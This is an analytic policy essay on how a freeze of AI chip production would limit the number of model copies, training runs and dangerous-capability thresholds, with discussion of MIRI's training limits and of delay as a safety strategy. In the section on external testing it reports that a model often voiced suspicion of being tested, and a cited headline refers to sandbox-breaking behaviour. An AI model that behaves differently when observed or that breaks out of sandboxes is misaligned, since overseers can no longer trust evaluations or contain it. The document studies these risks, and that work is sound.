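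Epoch AI estimated how much text the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with this model. It calibrated the estimate on 111 test runs, in which the chips reached about 65 percent of their specified arithmetic speed but 30 percent of their specified memory bandwidth. Dividing Epoch's results by the theoretical maximum gives the utilisation for the copies formula. The last column applies this utilisation to a model with a trillion active parameters running on the whole stock at the end of 2025.

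| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Kimi K2.6 output (tokens per second) | Implied utilisation | Copies of the larger model at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 8% | 160 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.4% | 48 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.2% | 4 million |

So 10 percent is reasonable for short requests and far too high for long ones. This is partly because of memory and partly because the chips also have to process the input, which makes up nearly all of the work in the last row. That row is probably too pessimistic for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and can keep the cache between steps instead of reprocessing everything. But SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move caches to slower storage.

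Li and Bye use projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate that the resulting chips could run enough copies of today's most capable models to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Most of those chips don't exist yet. The stock at the end of 2025 is about a seventh of what current growth would produce by the end of 2027, so it could match roughly 20 to 100 million employees. That is about a fortieth to an eighth of the 830 million that the formula gives for a trillion-parameter model, and long contexts may explain much of the difference.

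Running copies at high speed takes especially large amounts of compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected a leading company to run a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed. With Epoch AI's measured efficiencies and delays, a GB200 rack could give a single user of a trillion-parameter model only about 130 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, might raise this to nearly 400 tokens, or 300 words. Dean's forecast relies mostly on specialised inference chips, which would no longer arrive after a cutoff. Developers could still run many copies in parallel, but they would have trouble making each one think that fast.

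### More copies without new chips

The world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown much faster than its raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Their total peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold. The capacity figure is based on an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache and adds about 1,000 more.

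None of that growth would continue under a freeze. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index measures only hardware, not improvements in software or models. The index rose 4.6-fold because new chips increased computing power 2.6-fold and inference capacity per unit of computing power 1.8-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up half of the peak speed but 73 percent of the inference capacity, because its memory and the links between its chips suit inference.

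The date of a cutoff therefore matters even more for running models than for training them. At that pace, delaying the cutoff by a year would multiply the number of copies by 4.6, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow. It estimates that inference capacity per chip rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 and will rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the VR200.

Better serving software can get more output from unchanged chips. Nvidia claims that its software made GB200 chips up to five times as fast within four months on work that needs quick responses, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). This is a company's best case for a new chip, and early software leaves a lot to improve. Epoch AI's test of the GB300 with another model, Kimi K3, is a better guide to how much improvement remains. The chip produced about half the output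 that the index predicted, so perfect software would only double it.

Lower numerical precision would save little more memory. Epoch AI's estimates already assume 4-bit parameters, though the 8-bit caches they assume could perhaps be halved in size if the model still performed well with less precise values.

The largest gains would have to come from smaller models with the same ability, and prices suggest that such gains have been very large. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example, the cost of answering a doctoral-level science question with a given accuracy fell in less than 18 months from 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

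A freeze would preserve only part of this decline. Prices also fall because chips improve and competition cuts profit margins, but neither lets a fixed set of chips run more copies. Developers may also train models specifically for the benchmarks. By Tadepalli's figure, the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls 2.5-fold a year. That is a better guide than prices, although some of this progress may also depend on growing compute.

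With progress of 2.5-fold a year, the 400,000 copies of Cotra's model would become about 39 million in five years. If progress slowed as the ideas equation predicts for β = 1, there would be only 2.2 million. Chip failures would reduce both numbers. If the oldest chips fail first, the reduction would be smaller than for the training ceiling, because those chips contribute little to inference capacity.

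### Fewer copies that think for longer

Developers can also use the chips to get better answers. A model can reason at greater length before it replies, or produce many answers from which a program or another model picks the best. Both methods use more compute at run time but can replace some of the compute used in training.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much training compute developers could save by using more compute at run time. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), they found that 100 to 1,000 times as much run-time compute could reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. To reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, developers would need 100,000 to a million times as much run-time compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a less favourable example in which 100 times as much run-time compute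 has the same effect as only a tenfold increase in training compute.

The next table shows how this would reduce the 200 million copies of a trillion-parameter model. "Copies left" is the number that could still answer at their original rate.

| Run-time compute per answer | Equivalent increase in training compute | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (a mathematics benchmark) | 6-fold | 20 million |
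| 100 times (*GATE*) | 10-fold | 2 million |
| 1,000 times (a coding benchmark) | Over 100-fold | 200,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million times (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 200 to 2,000 |

In principle, the last row could cover the 1,400-fold gap that would remain at the end of 2026 between the end-2025 chips and the middle of Cotra's distribution. But it would have to start from the largest possible training run, which produces the 29-trillion-parameter model. The chips can run only 7 million copies of that model to begin with, and longer reasoning would reduce that to between 7 and 70. Longer reasoning also fills the cache, so the real number would be lower still.

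The exchange probably doesn't work that far for the hardest problems. According to *GATE*, most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and run time. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simple mathematical model in which a judge selects the best of several answers. In this model, extra answers help more than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, and a better judge can't help if none of the answers is right.

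In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam makes a similar argument about agents that work together. Adding agents solves many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains shrink very quickly on harder problems. He admits that the data are limited, and his projection to a billion agents goes far beyond them. One possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large group of agents.

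Developers could choose a different balance between the number of copies and thinking time for each task. They could run millions of quick copies for routine office work and a few thousand that think for a long time about AI research.

### Growth needs many copies and harm may not

The limit on copies could hold back rapid economic growth. Cotra's standard for transformative AI is an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which would take far more work in nearly every industry. Programming alone could use up much of the available capacity. Epoch AI estimates that if the software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 500 million tokens a second for long requests, even with a model as small as Kimi K2.6. With no new chips,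 prices would rise until only the most valuable uses were left.

How long a frozen stock of chips would fall short depends mainly on the size of the model. The stock could already run a trillion-parameter model for as many hours as all American knowledge workers work combined, if the model's contexts stayed short. Reaching that point with a model as large as Cotra's would take about four and a half years if algorithmic progress continued at its recent pace, or decades if it slowed.

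Harm that takes only a few copies would require far fewer chips. Three GB200 chips have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, and a single GB300 rack can hold the 29-trillion-parameter model. A thousand copies of the smaller model, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need about three GB200 racks for short requests and about 140 for very long ones. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025, so even 140 racks would be only 0.3 percent of the total.

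## Which dangerous capabilities lie below the ceiling

Since a few racks of chips can run a dangerous model, a cutoff prevents a dangerous capability only if nobody can train a model with that capability on the remaining chips. Any capability that a model already has lies below the compute ceiling, so a cutoff comes too late to prevent it.

### Thresholds that models have reached

Critical is the top level of the cybersecurity scale in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level.

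Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. To reach it, a model has to replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

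In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic still doesn't place its November model, Mythos 5.2, at CB-2.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing on 10 November that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs, or will run, at twice the pace expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build.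 One day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold.

| Threshold | Ability in brief | Status | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Attacks many well-defended systems without human help | Reached by GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Reached by Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Anthropic |
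| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces rare experts in developing new weapons | Not reached | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replaces all researchers or doubles the pace of progress | Declared met, based on expected models | 10 November 2026 | Zinner |

For Critical and CB-1, then, the developer's safeguards are the barrier between the capability and an attacker. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the model, has filters that block most biology research and high-risk security work, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A cutoff wouldn't strengthen the filters or make the model's parameters harder to steal.

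### Who decides whether a model has crossed

Developers write these definitions and judge their own models against them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also expects that companies could have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Outside testers have mostly agreed with Anthropic about individual models. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 supported the company's view that the model posed a low risk from automated research, and external tests of Opus 5.5 also supported Anthropic's judgement. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But Help Net Security reports that, of recent Claude models, this one most often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently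 in real use, so good test results are less reassuring.

The outside reviewers have been more critical of Anthropic's arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold by then.

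The dispute is over a very small margin. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report, according to Zinner. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's estimate for the year to October was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential evidence.

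Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the public then has to take METR's and Anthropic's word about a threshold that Anthropic wrote.

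### What a freeze would do to the other two thresholds

#### Automated research

The research threshold is the only one in the table that a cutoff might reverse, because it can be met by a rate of progress. Anthropic's example of the required pace starts from a normal year, in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress at double that rate fits two such years into one, an 81-fold increase.

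Once developers have used up their headroom after a cutoff, training compute stops growing, and threefold algorithmic progress a year gives only half the normal rate of progress on a logarithmic scale. To reach double the normal rate, algorithms would have to improve 81-fold in a year, which is four normal years of algorithmic progress. A company that had crossed the threshold could therefore drop back below it, although it would still have every AI system that had been speeding up its research.

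It would not drop back immediately, because the headroom allows larger runs for a few years. The Indian Express also quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic, but a cutoff would create one by causing a shortage of chips.

#### New biological and chemical weapons

No one knows how much more compute a model would need to reach CB-2. The growth in training compute since CB-1 came into question gives a rough comparison. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model gave this kind of help with known weapons. Epoch AI estimates that training Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative.

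Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 even with an estimated 70 times the effective compute of Opus 4. This estimate assumes that Mythos 5.1 took 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the informal figure for a large run in mid-2026, and that algorithms improved threefold a year between the two models.

A developer with the chips OpenAI was expected to have by the end of 2026 could do a run 14 times as large as that. If algorithms improve 6.5-fold over five years of a freeze, as the ideas equation predicts for β = 1 and a starting pace of threefold a year, the total gain is about 90-fold. If chips last six years on average, the total gain peaks at about 30-fold. So the frozen stock would leave room for an improvement about as large as the one from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1. If an improvement of that size is enough to reach CB-2, a cutoff only delays CB-2. Faster algorithmic progress, or a government that pooled several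 companies' chips, would leave more room.

However, models may lack something other than compute. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, but it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. If a model needs laboratory data that its developer doesn't have, a much larger training run might not help, but a fairly small one might be enough if the developer obtained that data.

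### Why these thresholds have no figure in FLOP

The comparison with Opus 4 assumes that reaching CB-2 takes a fixed number of FLOP, but there is no established way to calculate that number. Scaling laws estimate how well a model will predict the next token, whereas CB-2 depends on what a team of people could achieve with the model's help. That varies with the team's skills, the tools it gives the model and the safeguards it has to get around.

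Two models with the same training compute can also differ greatly in one dangerous skill. A developer can remove virology papers from the training text, or add the skill afterwards with a short run of reinforcement learning, without changing the total FLOP by much.

Even the link between compute and general ability is loose. Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute, using models whose compute is known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI doesn't use the method for models that reason at length before answering. Estimates based on a dangerous skill instead of a broad set of benchmarks would presumably be less accurate.

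Lawmakers nevertheless use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models they cover. None of these laws forbids training above its threshold or treats a smaller model as safe. Compute is convenient for deciding whom to regulate because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested.

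By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from a dozen developers that were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They include video generators such as Sora and an in-house model at the oil company Aramco. OpenAI's o4-mini is probably below this threshold because it is small, but it solves much harder mathematics problems than GPT-4, which is above it.

These thresholds are also far below the ceiling. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 20,000 H100e for 100 days, and the world's stock in September 2026 could support a run about 2,000 times as large.

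### More actors under the same ceiling

A frozen chip stock would limit the most capable model anyone can train, but catch-up progress would still let more groups match the models that already exist.

The table shows how many chips a 100-day run would need to reproduce a capability that needed the estimated compute of Opus 4 in May 2025. In every scenario, a cutoff comes at the end of 2026, and algorithms improve threefold a year until then. After the cutoff, algorithmic progress either slows or continues at the same pace.

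| Date | Algorithmic progress after the cutoff | FLOP needed | H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| End of 2026 | | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 |
| End of 2031 | Slowing, with β = 1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 780 |
| End of 2031 | Steady, threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²³ | 21 |

Twenty-one H100s fit in three ordinary servers. At that point, a cutoff wouldn't stop a group that wanted the capability, and tracking the world's large data centres wouldn't reveal the group. If progress were slower, the group would need a small data centre, which many companies and universities could still afford.

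Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, could bring the number of chips needed below the figures in the table. Anthropic is trying to stop others from distilling Claude without permission, according to Help Net Security.

Many groups wouldn't need to train a model from scratch. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and users can remove the safeguards with a little extra training. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, measured by its Capabilities Index. That estimate is a year old, and it may not hold for cyberattacks or biology, because a model can match another's overall score while being much weaker in one field. Once an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level, nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

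A cutoff could shorten the lag or lengthen it. The leaders would progress more slowly, which would give followers time to catch up. But followers get much of their progress by copying the leaders, so they too would slow down as they ran out of things to copy. In Gan's scenario for rival countries, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs a year to catch up.

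### MIRI's limits on training and research

Some people want limits on training itself, because developers could still reach many dangerous capabilities with existing chips if production stopped. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it can be made safe, published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100e in one cluster would have to register them and accept inspections.

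A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 1/200,000 of what the world's chips could support in September 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 30 percent utilisation would reach it in under five hours. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need more than three years, which is why a number as small as 16 makes sense under this limit.

MIRI wants such a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because a limit just below today's largest runs would soon stop working. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including much of the work on better training algorithms.

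The Opus 4 example shows how long the limit would hold without that restriction. Fitting the capability into 10²⁴ FLOP would require algorithms 150 times as efficient as those of May 2025. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take until the end of 2029, three years after the end of 2026. If progress instead slowed from the end of 2026, as the ideas equation predicts for β = 1, it would take about 23 years from then. A limit on training would itself slow research somewhat, because researchers could no longer test their methods in large runs. But the difference between three years and 23 is a good reason for MIRI to care about research as well.

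Enforcing a research ban is much harder than counting chips. A new algorithm may be a page of mathematics, and researchers can test some ideas on a few chips. Inspectors would have to watch particular people's work and distinguish forbidden research from permitted computer science. They would also need access to the information that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish. Governments that don't trust each other may refuse such inspections, and a country that keeps researching in secret would gain an advantage over those that comply.

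The limits would also stop safety researchers from training new large models to test their methods on. Models that had already reached Critical or CB-1 would still exist when the agreement took effect. MIRI's proposal is therefore much better suited to preventing superintelligence than to removing the capabilities in the first two rows of the table of thresholds.

### Delay as a goal in itself

Others would accept a delay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic has since moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company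 wants to use the time to better protect its model parameters and raise its alignment standards, and is moving dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring.

A company that slows down alone may only let others take the lead. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stopped while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. A chip cutoff would avoid part of this problem only if it applied to everyone, including Huawei's factories.

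A freeze could also help countries keep an agreement to pause AI development. In Gan's model of such agreements, two countries stop improving their AI but their chip stocks keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly breaks the agreement could catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Because this leaves the leader less time to react, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If chip stocks stayed constant, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, although secret work on algorithms could still shorten it.

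#### Whether the time would be well spent

Delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time to solve safety problems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this trade-off for the period from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

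Half of the risk comes from using capable models and builds up month by month. The other half comes from each step to a stronger model, however long that step takes. Safety research reduces both, and with 5 percent of a company's compute, it halves the risk at any given capability level about every eight months.

If a chip freeze starts at the beginning of the period, the 18 months in these equations become 32, as in the earlier calculation of delays. The next table shows the resulting risk when safety gets its normal 5 percent of compute and when it gets 25 percent, with the additional compute diverted from serving customers.

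| | 5 percent of compute for safety | 25 percent of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock keeps growing | 75% | 46% |
| Chip stock frozen | 63% | 26% |

The freeze alone lowers the risk by only 12 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model while safety research catches up. Moving compute to safety lowers it by 29 points without any freeze, and the two together work much better than either alone. This would mean worse service for customers at a time when no new chips were arriving.

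These results assume that the speed of safety research depends on its share of a company's compute and not on the number of chips, which favours the freeze. Without a freeze, the company would have eight times as many chips by the end of the 18 months, and 5 percent of them would support far more safety experiments. If safety research ran about 15 percent slower under the freeze than without it, the benefit of the freeze would disappear. If it ran half as fast, the risk would rise to about 95 percent.

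Safety researchers need chips to train models for testing alignment methods and to run large numbers of experiments on what happens inside models. Safeguards also use chips, because filters have to check requests and Anthropic plans to have AI systems analyse logs of all its critical development work. But some safety work is mostly thinking, writing and talking to other people. Gan assumes that half of normal progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, but this is a guess, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on it.

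A cutoff would also rule out the approach that works best in Gan's paper, in which a company puts all its compute into safety research before it starts to improve its models. Because its chip stock quadruples every year, a company that waits a year can follow the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the freed compute into more safety research. In one version, the risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. With a frozen stock, waiting would not give the company more chips, so every chip it gave to safety would have to come from customers or development.
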